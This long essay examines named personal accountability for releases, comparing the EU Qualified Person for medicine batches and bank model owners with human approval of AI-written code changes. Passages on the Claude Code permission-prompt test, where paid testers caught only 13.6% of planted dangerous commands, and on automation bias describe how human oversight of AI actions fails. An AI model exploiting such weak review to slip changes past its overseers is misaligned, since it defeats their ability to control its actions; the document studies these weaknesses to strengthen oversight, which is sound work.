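# Named personal accountability for releases: the EU Qualified Person, bank model owners and AI-made changes

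## What it means to put one person's name to a release

Under a rule of named personal accountability, a firm cannot release a batch, a model or a change on its corporate authority alone. An identified individual, the named signatory, must first sign for it or hold formal responsibility for it. In the European Union, a Qualified Person must certify every batch of a medicine before sale, and in a bank, a model owner is accountable for how a model is built and used and how it performs. Software mostly has no equivalent. Engineers routinely approve each other's changes, but usually as colleagues whose approval doesn't put a professional licence at risk.

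Suppose an engineer at a bank is reviewing a change to the code that calculates overdraft charges, and an AI system wrote all four hundred lines of it. The tests pass, and the bank's rules require a human to approve the change before it goes live. Someone in the risk department proposes making the approving engineer personally liable, so that if the change overcharges a hundred thousand customers, she pays a fine or loses the right to do the job. The proposal is meant to make her read the code properly. It might do that, or she might sign exactly as before and worry about it more.

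### How much code AI systems write

Her position is already normal at some of the companies that build AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next '26* that AI generated 75% of the company's new code as of April, up from 50% the previous autumn. The share was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

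Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, a newer figure from the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. This figure and the 80% for May may count different things, so they don't necessarily show a trend. The May figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic could attribute to Claude, and the company thinks it is an underestimate. The prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes.

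These figures are all self-reported by firms that sell coding tools. Infobae notes that the prospectus acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Outsiders have doubted such claims before. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that this was not true even at Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, Pichai called his own figure "meaningless" in October 2026 because AI now influences every part of the code Google touches. Nobody has measured the share across the industry. The closest substitute is a survey by the software company Sonar, in which respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly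 assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, as reported in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

The volume of code matters more to a signatory than the share written by AI. If AI wrote 90% of the code but the total stayed the same, she would have no more to read. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of a post that Anthropic published in October 2026, puts the number of changes entering the company's main codebase at about 2,500 a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. If a human spent ten minutes on each change, review would have taken about 52 people working eight-hour days on nothing else in May, and more than 625 in September, at a company with 5,300 employees. Anthropic had already called human code review "a new bottleneck" in June.

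The Claude Code team, which makes Anthropic's coding agent, has reduced the number of human approvals it requires. An automated classifier sorts each change by risk. According to @IT, a low-risk change that passes the automated checks needs no human approval, a medium-risk change needs approval from one person, and a high-risk change needs it from two. So at one of the leading firms, some AI-made changes (changes to software, a model or a process that an AI system wrote or designed) no longer need a human's approval. A rule of personal liability would either apply only to the changes that people still approve, or force the firm to restore human approval for the rest.

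### Four things that go by the name of accountability

When people say that somebody should be accountable for a release, they may mean any of four things. Most confusion about the proposal comes from assuming that establishing one also establishes the others.

*Being named* means that a record connects the release to an individual. This takes almost no extra work for software, since the tools that manage code changes can log who approved what. The overdraft engineer is named as soon as she clicks the button, even if nobody ever looks at the record.

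The individual has the *power to refuse*, and a refusal stops the release. This power depends partly on formal rights and partly on what happens to people who use them. If the engineer's manager can reassign the change to a more obliging colleague within the hour, she can withhold her name but cannot stop the release.

A rule, contract or professional standard gives the signer a *duty to check* the release before signing, and ideally specifies what the check involves. Without that duty, a signature may mean only that the signer saw the release.

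The *penalty* falls on the individual personally if the release goes wrong or the check was inadequate. Personal liability covers fines, bans, professional discipline, civil claims and prosecution. A fine that the employer quietly reimburses is hardly a penalty in this sense, though it may look like one from outside.

In practice, a person can easily have some of these elements without the others. Pichai describes the AI-generated code at Google as "approved by engineers". Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes its engineers as "owning final approval" in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Both phrases imply that a human has a say over the release and perhaps could refuse it, but not that an engineer who approves a bad change will suffer for it. "Owning" can mean all four elements or only the first.

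Having a signatory can be worse than having none. Someone who is named on the record and faces a penalty, but has no power to refuse a release, is there to absorb blame. She can't make the release safer because she can't stop it when she finds a problem. Someone with the power and the duty to refuse, but no penalty, is in a much better position to help, and plenty of conscientious reviewers work on those terms. The risk department proposes to add the penalty, but it's worth asking first whether the engineer is already named on the record and has both the power and the duty to refuse.

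### Liability for the outcome and liability for carelessness

Any rule that penalises the person who signed for a release has to define when the penalty applies. Under strict liability, the engineer who signed for the overdraft change pays because it overcharged customers, however thorough she was. Under fault liability, she pays only if she failed to take the care that the standard required. The UK regime for senior managers in finance is based on fault, and the test is whether the manager took reasonable steps.

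An hour of checking can save her more under fault liability than under strict liability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a change she approves without checking has a 2% chance of causing harm, that an hour's proper checking would cut this to 1%, and that the fine is £50,000. Under strict liability, the hour cuts her expected fine from £1,000 to £500. Under fault liability, if the required standard is an hour's checking and the tribunal can tell whether she did it, the hour cuts her expected fine from £1,000 to zero, which saves her twice as much.

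The advantage of fault liability depends on the tribunal seeing what she did. If it can see only a completed checklist, she can avoid the £1,000 by completing the checklist without finding anything out. Strict liability doesn't have this problem because nobody needs to reconstruct how careful she was. It also gives her a reason to go beyond the standard if a second hour would catch more. Its drawback is that even the most careful engineer carries a £500 expected loss on every change she signs, so if she signs dozens a week, she has good reason to find other work.

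A firm or regulator can designate the accountable person before release, so that she reviews the change knowing she would face the consequences. Alternatively, investigators can identify someone after harm by going back through the records until they find a person who worked on the change. Only designation beforehand can reliably affect the review of that particular change. A person designated in advance can ask for more evidence, demand more time or decline the role. If blame is assigned only afterwards, five people may each have contributed to the release, and each can reasonably expect the investigation to settle on one of the other four. The threat of blame still affects all of them, but weakly, and the person eventually blamed may be whoever left the clearest records.

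An approval log shares features with both designation and later identification. It records the engineer's name before the release, as designation does. But if nobody told her that she could be penalized for approving the release, having her name in the log would influence her review no more than being identified afterwards.

### Telling a review from a signature

The proposal depends on the quality of the review that the signature is supposed to certify. A review is substantive if the signatory examines evidence that could reveal a fault and is able to refuse, and nominal if they sign without an examination that could change the decision. Nominal review need not involve dishonesty. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports hearing from customers that developers are stretched thin and that many code changes "get skims rather than deep reads". Anthropic was selling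 an automated reviewer, so it had a reason to stress the problem. Still, the typical nominal review is probably a skim by a tired, well-meaning person.

The two kinds of review look identical in the record because both end in an approval. To tell them apart, an outsider has to look beyond the record, and three things are fairly practical to check.

Time per item is the easiest evidence of review to collect. If an engineer approved four hundred lines in forty seconds, she did not read them. But an hour between opening the change and approving it doesn't show that she did, because she may have spent that hour on something else. The number of reviews doesn't help much either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, but that count doesn't show how much human attention the change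 received.

How often the signatory refuses is more informative, since a signatory who never refuses anything is of little use. But a low refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the items were bad. Suppose 20 changes in every 1,000 contain a serious fault. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 20 and approve 98% of the changes, only two percentage points fewer than a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. A reviewer who refused 20 changes at random would have the same refusal rate as the perfect reviewer but would catch, on average, fewer than one of the faults.

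A firm can get around this problem by deliberately planting faults. It adds changes with known defects to the queue, counts how many the signatory catches, and makes sure none goes live. Because the firm knows how many bad items there are, it can measure how reliably the signatory catches them, which is what the signature is meant to assure. This takes more work, and small samples can mislead. An engineer who catches 10 of 20 planted faults could have a true catch rate anywhere from roughly 27% to 73%.

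Anthropic has run a similar test on a more routine kind of approval, the prompts in which Claude Code asks its user for permission to run a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people approve 97% of these requests in ordinary use. That rate could reflect careful users and harmless commands, so it can't show how often people would catch a dangerous one. To measure this, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, swapped in a dangerous command that looked like a routine request. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after fifty or more earlier prompts in the session. An automated check caught 89%. The testers' 13.6% is very low, even considering that Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with the automated check and that paid testers, unlike a liable signatory, have little at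 stake in a wrong click.

Firms more often track outcomes. The Claude Code team tracks the share of changes it later has to reverse, which @IT reports fell by more than 40% between June and September 2026 while the number of changes more than doubled. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* quotes Pichai as saying that reversals fell by a third in the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its newest model. These results are good if they hold up, but they are weak evidence about human review, because reversals would also fall if the AI systems wrote better code and the approvers stopped reading it.

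One reason people tend to stop reading is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. People miss a fault because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its wrong advice even when contrary evidence is on the screen. A reviewer with limited time should check a reliable source less than an unreliable one, so relying on a machine is not in itself a bias. But after a long run of correct outputs, she learns that checking finds nothing, and she applies that lesson to the one output where it would have found something. Anthropic says that an automated reviewer reads every proposed change to its code before it can merge. A human approver in such a system is looking at work that one machine has written and another has passed.

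## The EU Qualified Person: how a batch is certified and who answers for it

The Qualified Person (QP) decides whether to certify, in her own name, a batch of tablets that other people mixed, pressed and tested, and she relies on records that other people made. An engineer who approves a change that one AI system wrote and another passed is in much the same position. But the engineer usually has no equivalent of the law that keeps a batch off the market until the QP certifies it, or of the authority that can suspend a QP who neglects her duties.

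### Where the role comes from

European Community law created the role of Qualified Person (QP) in 1975. According to Pharmaceutical Technology's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* (2010), that was long before Europe had common rules of good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for how factories make and test medicines. Lawmakers therefore created the role before they agreed on most of what a QP should check. They also didn't specify the QP's position in the company. A QP may head the quality department, work under its head, or report directly to senior management. Even the head of manufacturing can be the QP if qualified, so the person under pressure to ship batches may also certify them.

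The current legal basis is *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), the EU's code for human medicines. Article 48 requires every company authorised to manufacture medicines to have at least one QP "permanently and continuously" at its disposal.

Article 49 sets the qualifications. According to Pharmaceutical Technology's summary, the usual route is a four-year university course in pharmacy. Graduates in medicine, chemistry, biology and a few related subjects can also qualify if they make up any required subjects their course left out. The required subjects include physics, microbiology and toxicology. The candidate also needs two years' practical experience of analysing and testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer, or less after a longer degree. The national authority must then register or approve her.

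Under Article 51, the QP's central duty is to ensure that each batch complies with national law and with its marketing authorisation, the licence that fixes what a product contains and how the company makes it. She certifies each batch's compliance in a register, which must stay available to inspectors for at least five years. Her responsibility applies "without prejudice to" her relationship with the manufacturer, so in effect she can't excuse a bad certificate by saying that her employer wanted the batch shipped.

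Article 52 leaves discipline to the member states. They can enforce the QP's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and they may suspend a QP as soon as proceedings against her begin.

A directive takes effect only through national law, so these four articles can produce rather different jobs, such as a scientist who reads batch records or a director who oversees the people reading them. In 2010, when the United Kingdom was still a member state, its professional bodies for biologists, pharmacists and chemists assessed whether their members were eligible and kept a register of QPs. France requires its version, the *pharmacien responsable*, to be a pharmacist and a member of the company's board. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, this board member delegates the duties to the quality organisation and performs none of them personally.

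### What the 2026 reform changes

The EU has now agreed a replacement for the Directive. The European Parliament's press release *EU:n lääkealaa koskevat uudet säännöt* (2026) announced final approval of the pharmaceutical reform on 25 November 2026, and CaleaEuropeana.ro's *Reformă istorică în sectorul farmaceutic european* (2026) lists the new directive among the laws approved that day. The new directive repeals the 2001 Directive, as ECA's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) explains, but not immediately. Publication in the EU's Official Journal starts a 24-month transition for many of the provisions, according to law firm Sidley's analysis, *EU Pharma Package* (2026). QPs will therefore probably keep certifying batches under the old articles into 2028.

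| 2001 Directive | Subject | New directive | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 48 | A QP always available | Article 151 | The QP must live and work in the EU |
| Article 49 | Qualifications | Article 152 and Annex III | The conditions move to an annex, and the employer and the QP must both make sure that her experience suits the products |
| Article 51 | Certifying each batch | Article 153 | The QP also supervises and audits decentralised sites |
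| Article 52 | Discipline and suspension | Article 154 | A suspension applies to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned |

The new article numbers come from the compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in February 2026. DG SANTE, the Commission's health department, warned in *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026) that legal references could still change during the linguistic check, although the content was final.

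The reform of EU pharmaceutical legislation keeps the Qualified Person's duty to certify each batch almost word for word. It also will not make qualifying for the role easier. ECA's *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* concludes that moving the qualification conditions to an annex brings no "real relief".

The largest addition concerns decentralised sites, where staff carry out manufacturing or testing steps away from the main plant. The QP of the central site will answer for them. She must audit them regularly, visit them from time to time and confirm in writing that the manufacturer has verified their compliance. The legislators evidently foresaw that one QP could end up responsible for many sites she seldom sees, because Article 151 requires the resources at the central site to be "commensurate with the number of decentralised sites and their activity".

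That rule covers workload, and a signatory for AI-made changes would need one like it. Articles 151 to 154 have no similar rule on how many batches one QP may certify. The manufacturer has a general duty to enable the QP to do her job, for example by giving her the necessary resources and access to premises, electronic systems and documents. A QP with too many batches could appeal to that duty, but she would have to argue with the company that pays her about what "necessary" means.

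### How a batch gets its certificate

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), a part of the EU's GMP guide that has applied since April 2016, sets a fixed order for certifying and releasing a batch. The company checks how it made and tested the batch, the QP certifies it, and only then may the company move it into saleable stock. Until the QP certifies it, the batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to an approved site, and the company needs physical or electronic safeguards to prevent uncertified stock from being released.

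This arrangement gives the QP a stronger power to refuse than most reviewers have. She doesn't have to persuade anyone to stop the batch, because it isn't released if she does nothing. A manager can't hand the batch to just any obliging colleague, because only another QP can replace her, and that person's name then goes into the register.

Section 1.2 of the annex requires the QP to have "detailed knowledge of the steps for which they are taking responsibility". She should also be able to prove that she has kept up her training on the type of product, the production processes, technical advances and changes to GMP. So a QP who has spent her career on tablets can't simply cover for a colleague who certifies vaccines. She could meet the formal qualifications in Article 49 and still lack the knowledge the annex requires.

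Few people know in detail everything that happens to a modern medicine, and section 1.4 allows QPs to divide the responsibility. Suppose a plant in Spain presses the tablets and a plant in Belgium packs them. The Spanish QP confirms that her site did its part in accordance with GMP and the agreement between the sites. The Belgian QP certifies the finished batch. She may take responsibility for every stage, or share it with her Spanish colleague under a document that both have formally agreed. The document should also specify in advance who assesses the effect of any deviation. This is probably its most useful provision, because two people who share responsibility can each assume that the other is dealing with a problem.

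Section 1.6 lists three things that the QP must *personally* ensure before she certifies. The company's manufacturing authorisation must permit the certification, the company must have met any additional duties under national law, and the certification must go into the register. These are all administrative, so a person could ensure them without knowing whether the tablets contain the right drug.

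Section 1.7 lists 21 scientific and technical checks that the QP must ensure are done but may delegate to trained staff or outside firms. They include whether the factory followed GMP, auditors have inspected the sites that make the active substance, the records are complete, the test results meet the specification, and staff have finished investigating anything that went wrong. Under point 1.7.15, someone must have evaluated the impact of any changes to manufacturing or testing and completed any additional checks. If an AI system redesigned part of the process, the change would come to the QP under this point.

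The Qualified Person remains responsible for any task she delegates. She will have to rely on the company's quality system, which the annex permits, but she should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". When she certifies a batch, she is therefore also judging the system that produced it.

The annex gives the most detail on well-founded reliance for cases where an outside firm has audited a supplier. The audit report should describe in detail the areas audited. The QP should make sure that someone has given the report a final written assessment and approved it, and that she can see the supporting documents. She should know of any audit outcome with a critical impact on product quality before she certifies the affected batches. The company should repeat audits at intervals that reflect the risk.

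A batch of medicine imported from outside the EU must undergo new laboratory analysis in a member state, including measurement of at least all its active substances, unless the EU has an arrangement with the exporting country that makes this unnecessary. The analysis is expensive, but it gives the QP evidence that the original manufacturer didn't produce, and so a chance to discover errors in the manufacturer's records that she couldn't find by reading them.

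None of this guarantees substantive review. The QP's register entry is the same whether they only confirm that a delegate ticked each of the 21 points or read the deviation reports and question an audit that found nothing.

### A batch that overheated

A QP's judgment shows most clearly when a batch passes its tests despite a problem during manufacturing. In an invented example, the marketing authorisation for a blood-pressure tablet fixes the drying temperature at 55 to 60°C. During one batch, the dryer reaches 68°C for twenty minutes before an operator notices. The laboratory tests the finished tablets, and every result is within specification.

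The QP can't certify this batch normally, because the company didn't make it as the authorisation requires. Section 3 of the annex still allows her to certify it, on several conditions. The active substance, the other ingredients, the packaging and the finished tablets must all meet their registered specifications, which they do. The deviation must be unexpected, and nobody planned to run the dryer at 68°C. The company must also investigate the deviation thoroughly and correct the root cause. Here the investigators find a faulty temperature sensor and replace it.

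Even if the batch passes its tests, someone then has to assess the risk and establish that the potential impact on quality, safety and efficacy is *negligible*. Older company data showing that the drug withstands 80°C for several hours, for example, would support that conclusion well. The assessors should also consider adding the batch to the stability programme, in which the laboratory keeps testing stored tablets to see how they age. If the QP is satisfied with all this, she may certify the batch, but the annex doesn't oblige her to.

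Her permission to certify the batch depends on the facts of the case. If the tablets dissolve more slowly than the specification allows, section 3 doesn't apply and she can't certify the batch, even if the risk seems negligible. If the sensor is still faulty, nobody has corrected the root cause. If the dryer has run at 68°C for the past six batches and the company wants to continue, the deviation is hardly unexpected any more, and the company may need to apply for a change to its marketing authorisation. If the product is a biological medicine such as a vaccine, the assessors must consider that a departure from the approved process can affect safety and efficacy in unexpected ways.

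The dryer still matters after the tablets have passed, because a laboratory destroys most of the tablets it tests and so can test only a few. Suppose the heat damaged 1% of the tablets and the laboratory checks 20 tablets from the batch individually. The chance that all 20 are sound is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%, so the batch would usually pass. The QP needs the deviation report as well as the laboratory certificate because evidence about the process can reveal a fault that the test results miss. The overdraft code can also pass all its tests and still be faulty, since the tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

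The example also shows how much the QP depends on other people. Under section 3, she should be aware of any deviation that could affect compliance, but if the operator doesn't record that the dryer overheated, she will see a clean file and certify the batch in good faith.

### Who answers when a bad batch gets out

The European Commission says one purpose of controlling batch release is to let investigators readily identify every QP involved if there is a defect or recall. An article in Pharmaceutical Technology describes the role as giving national authorities "perfect recourse within a short timeframe". One of the article's two authors chaired the advisory board of the European QP Association, so he was describing his own profession's exposure.

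The marketing authorisation holder has ultimate responsibility for a medicine's performance over its lifetime. Under the new directive, companies with a manufacturing authorisation also count as producers under the EU's law on defective products, and an injured patient can claim damages from a producer without proving carelessness. The QP is personally liable in addition to the companies, mainly to discipline her, since one employee could rarely compensate everyone harmed by a bad batch.

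EU law is less clear about whether the QP is liable only if she was careless. Article 51 makes her responsible for *securing* that every batch complies, which sounds like strict liability, where she would answer for any non-compliant batch however careful she had been. But the power to suspend her concerns a failure to fulfil her duties, and Annex 16 allows her to rely on others when that reliance is well founded. Together, these rules look closer to fault liability. A QP who certified the overheated batch after a proper investigation should be in a much better position than one who never opened the report, even if both batches turn out to be bad. However, the EU sets neither the penalty nor the standard of proof, so the outcome depends on national law, and the same mistake could have different consequences in Germany and France.

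Suspension is the only sanction that the Directive names. An employer can't take it on for the QP, as it could by paying a fine, and it can begin before anyone has established that the QP did something wrong. The new rule that a suspension covers all the manufacturing authorisations concerned will most affect contract QPs, who work for companies as independent providers, because one disputed batch at one client could stop them from certifying for the others.

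A penalty of this kind gives the QP a reason to refuse doubtful batches, but the company can retaliate if she does, because it sets her salary and decides whether to keep her. EU law gives her some protection by requiring the company to inform the authority immediately if it replaces her unexpectedly. An inspector may then ask why she left the week after she blocked a shipment. A company with only one QP also has a practical reason to keep her, because it can't release anything after she leaves until it finds a successor. Neither stops the company from dismissing her, and a larger company could ask another of its QPs to look at the batch. The second QP would still have to take the deviation into account and would know that a colleague had refused to sign, which is awkward enough to deter many people, though perhaps not someone who wants the first QP's job.

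It is hard to measure how much the QP system improves medicines. Every finished batch in the EU needs a QP's certificate, so there are no uncertified European batches to compare. A comparison with another country's defect rates would also reflect differences in factories, inspectors and reporting rules. Researchers could learn more within Europe by comparing QPs who certify a few batches a week with those who certify dozens, or by checking whether deviations surface more often when the QP doesn't report to the head of production. Even then, a low defect rate could come from the QP's training or her power to hold a batch, so it would not by itself show that the threat of suspension made her careful.

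### The American alternative

The United States has no QP. American manufacturers must have a quality control unit, whose responsibilities Pharmaceutical Technology compares to those of the heads of manufacturing and quality control in Europe. The unit is a department, and no registered individual has to risk her professional standing on each batch.

Courts can still convict an individual afterwards. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a national supermarket chain after inspectors found rodents in one of its food warehouses. The president hadn't caused the infestation, and he said he had delegated sanitation to subordinates he trusted. The statute he violated also covers medicines, so the decision applies to drug company executives too.

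The Court held that the government only had to prove that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. It didn't have to prove that he took part in the violation or knew about it. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. This defense limits the risk of convicting someone who was named but had no power to refuse, though it doesn't help an officer who had the power and wasn't paying attention.

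Delegation didn't protect the president, partly because earlier warnings about the company's warehouses had put him on notice that his arrangements weren't working. The European test of whether a QP's reliance is well founded is much the same. In both systems, a person can rely on subordinates until she has reason to know they're failing.

The two systems probably affect the review of a particular batch very differently, though, because only the QP reviews the file before release. An American executive has good reason to fund the quality unit and act on warnings, but he will never see most batches. If a bank copied the *Park* approach for AI-made changes, its head of engineering would fear liability, but the engineer who approves the overdraft code might notice no difference unless the head of engineering put some of that pressure on him.

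### What happens when an AI system does the work

In July 2025, European regulators proposed rules on which AI output people in drug factories may rely on, in a draft of a new Annex 22 to the GMP guide. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* invited comments on the draft and on revised rules for documentation and computerised systems. The version published by PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

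Under the draft, a model must be static, so that it doesn't go on learning while in use, and deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output (Drapeau, 2026, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*). A frozen image classifier that spots cracked vials could qualify. Generative AI, including the large language models behind chatbots, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use it for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

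In the case of the overheated tablets, a language model could probably search old files and summarise earlier dryer faults for the investigators. If it determined the root cause itself and the QP relied on that to certify the batch, the model would influence a decision about product quality. Drapeau uses a similar pair of tasks to argue that evidence that a model can do one isn't evidence that it can do the other, even with the same records.

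He also identifies several controls in the draft that a company would find very hard to apply to a language model. Test data must be independent of training data, but a company that buys access to a model usually can't inspect what its developer trained it on. The company must also control changes to the model, but the developer may update it without the company noticing. A QP would face both problems too. She might have excellent evidence in March that she could rely on a model, but be using a different one by June because the developer had updated it.

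The draft calls for more human checking when a company has tested a model less thoroughly. Under section 3.3, if a company has reduced its testing because the model's output feeds into a human decision, it should monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any other manual process. Under section 10.5, a person may have to review or test every output. Drapeau concludes that the less assurance a company has about the model, the more it needs about the reviewer. He advises companies on qualifying staff to work with AI, so the conclusion suits his business, but it follows from the text.

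Human review may be weakest where the draft would rely on it most. Suppose a model gives the wrong root cause in 5 investigations out of 100. If reviewers caught wrong answers as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers caught planted commands, 13.6% of the time, they would miss more than 4 of the 5. A trained QP who risks suspension might do far better, but that would need to be measured, not assumed. Section 3.3 is valuable because it treats the reviewer's performance as something to monitor. Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers can detect specific faults, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure.

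He is firmer about responsibility, arguing that people and models can share the work but not the signature. Stassen (2025), in *The European Qualified Person*, similarly argues that AI can help a QP find anomalies and trends but can't currently replace her scientific judgment or legal accountability. An American case from April 2026, which Drapeau describes, suggests that regulators agree. The Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to a company that had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The agency held the unit to its ordinary duty to review them.

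The draft's exclusion of generative AI may be dropped. IFPMA (2026), the drug industry's international federation, still described it as part of the draft in March. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that regulators had finished reviewing the comments by April, and that many respondents opposed a categorical ban on any particular technology. They preferred rules based on how critical the use is and what controls surround it.

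The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates the inspectors drafting the annex, then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA said it was still considering the consultation results and wanted expert advice on possible guardrails. The first topic in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) was regulatory pathways for adaptive and probabilistic models, which the draft annex would have kept out of critical uses. GMP-Publishing's *Annex 22* lists accountability and human oversight among the subjects EMA wanted input on.

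No final text had appeared by 11 August, when Drapeau checked, and the inspectors planned to give one to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a software vendor's guide updated on 19 October, still described the annex as a draft. The exclusion remains a proposal. In the meantime, a QP whose company uses a language model has to apply the 2015 test from Annex 16 and satisfy herself that her reliance on the model is well founded.

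## Model owners and senior managers in banks

A Qualified Person who relies on a language model has to judge a tool she can't fully inspect. Banks have long had a similar problem with the statistical models they use to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much capital to hold. The manager who acts on a model's output usually can't tell by looking whether it is right. Banks typically make one person, the model owner, accountable for the model and have other people look for faults in it. In the United States the owner answers to her employer. In the United Kingdom a senior manager also answers to regulators, who can fine or ban her, for how the bank controls its models.

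### From developer to owner to validator

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, gives the fullest official description of these roles. It was issued by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies withdrew it in April 2026, but its division of labour is still the easiest way to understand how a bank controls a model.

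Suppose a bank wants a model to set customers' overdraft limits. A developer writes down what the model is for, chooses the data and the method, and documents both. She then tests the model, including with extreme inputs and in unusual market conditions, to find where it stops working. If she built it on the records of salaried customers, it may set the wrong limits for self-employed customers, and she should document that too.

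The overdraft model's owner might be the head of current accounts, since the guidance generally makes business units responsible for the risk in the models they use. She has to ensure that staff develop, implement and use the model properly, and that it has been validated and approved. She must also promptly identify new or changed models and give the validators the information they need. If an AI system rewrites part of the model, the validators may therefore learn of it only if she notices the change and reports it.

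The validator checks whether the model works. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied the guidance, says validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. Developers and users may do some of the validation work, but an independent person must then review it critically and do further checks.

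To validate a model, the validator examines its design and the evidence for it, monitors whether staff are using it as intended, and compares its predictions with what happened. This comparison can expose faults that can't be seen in the documents. Suppose a model predicts that 300 of 10,000 customers will fail to repay their overdrafts within a year, but 420 do. If customers defaulted independently of one another, chance would rarely move the total more than about 35 away from 300. A recession could have caused the excess, so the validator still has to find out whether the model was at fault. But she now has evidence that didn't come from the developer, much as a QP gets independent evidence when a laboratory in the EU retests an imported batch.

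Several people can stop a bank from using a model. The owner can decline to use it, and senior management can overrule an owner who wants to go ahead. The most important formal power belongs to the control staff, who manage validation and monitor limits on models. Under the 2011 guidance, they should have the authority to restrict a model's use. They could also let a bank use a model temporarily without the usual validation, subject to controls such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on use until then.

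This is a weaker barrier than the quarantine around a batch of medicine, because the bank is already using the model to set overdraft limits under a temporary exception while the validator works. If she finds a fault in the third month, the bank may have to withdraw limits that customers are using. She then has to persuade people to reverse lending decisions, rather than just decline to sign.

Material changes to an existing model's structure or technique also need validation before the bank uses them, as does any redevelopment. Minor changes don't necessarily need it, which is sensible because a bank can't revalidate a model every time someone corrects a label. But somebody has to decide which changes are material. A rule based on the number of lines changed would misclassify some of them, because a four-line change made by AI can alter a model's results more than a 400-line rewrite.

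Internal audit checks the whole arrangement. Auditors look at whether validation happens on time and whether the inventory of models is complete, and they assess the validators' objectivity, competence and standing in the organisation. Their job is to find out whether the validators have the right incentives to discover and report problems, not to validate the models again. This check on incentives is the closest the guidance comes to testing for review in name only.

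### What makes a challenge effective

The 2011 guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends on the reviewer's incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer who lacks any of these will probably produce a nominal review, because she won't look hard for faults, won't be able to find them, or won't be able to get the bank to act on them.

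A validator's influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the bank and the support of higher management. A junior validator may have authority on paper but lack stature and support. If she reports that the overdraft model overstates repayment by a third, the head of current accounts can reply that she doesn't understand the business. If senior managers usually side with the person who brings in the revenue, her next report is likely to be milder.

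The guidance relies on separating validators from developers, and on suitable pay practices and corporate culture, to give validators an incentive to challenge models. It doesn't propose fining a validator who misses a fault. A bank could therefore meet this standard without personal liability, provided that validators' pay and promotion don't depend on approving models.

The Federal Reserve and OCC were wary of relying on a model's users to challenge it. Users may know the business better than anyone, but they tend to question only the parts of a model that affect their own results. They are also less likely to question errors in their favour, so those are mostly the errors that remain. The head of current accounts complains if the overdraft model underestimates how many customers will repay, because she loses business. If it overestimates, she lends more and hits her targets for a year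 or two before the losses appear.

Relying on the model owner's accountability alone is awkward because she runs or works in the business that benefits. Banks therefore hold her accountable but have someone else examine the model independently. The proposal to penalise the engineer who approves the overdraft code would give both roles to one person. The engineer would then have a stake in the result, which validators are supposed to avoid. Unlike the owner, she would gain nothing from a profitable error, but she might refuse sound changes to protect herself.

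The guidance also covers models whose vendors won't disclose the code. A bank can still vary the inputs and see how the outputs change, or compare the model with another one. If the overdraft model sets very different limits for two customers who differ only by £10 a month in income, the gap needs explaining. The bank should also get the vendor's test results and track the model's performance on its own customers. A reviewer could do much of this with an AI-made change without reading every line, though she would learn only about the cases she tried.

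### What a US model owner stood to lose

The guidance gave the model owner "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" within the framework set by the bank's own policies and procedures. If the overdraft model failed, its owner's employer could cut her bonus, move her or dismiss her. The guidance did not create a licence that a regulator could revoke or make it an offence to own a bad model.

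US regulators have statutory powers over individuals in banks, including fines and industry bans for breaking the law or for unsafe practices. The OCC used them in January 2020 against John Stumpf, a former chief executive of Wells Fargo, who accepted a ban and a $17.5 million penalty over the bank's sales practices. Owning a model makes a person easier to identify but doesn't in itself make her liable under these powers. An owner could face them if her own conduct met the legal test, and so could a developer or a director.

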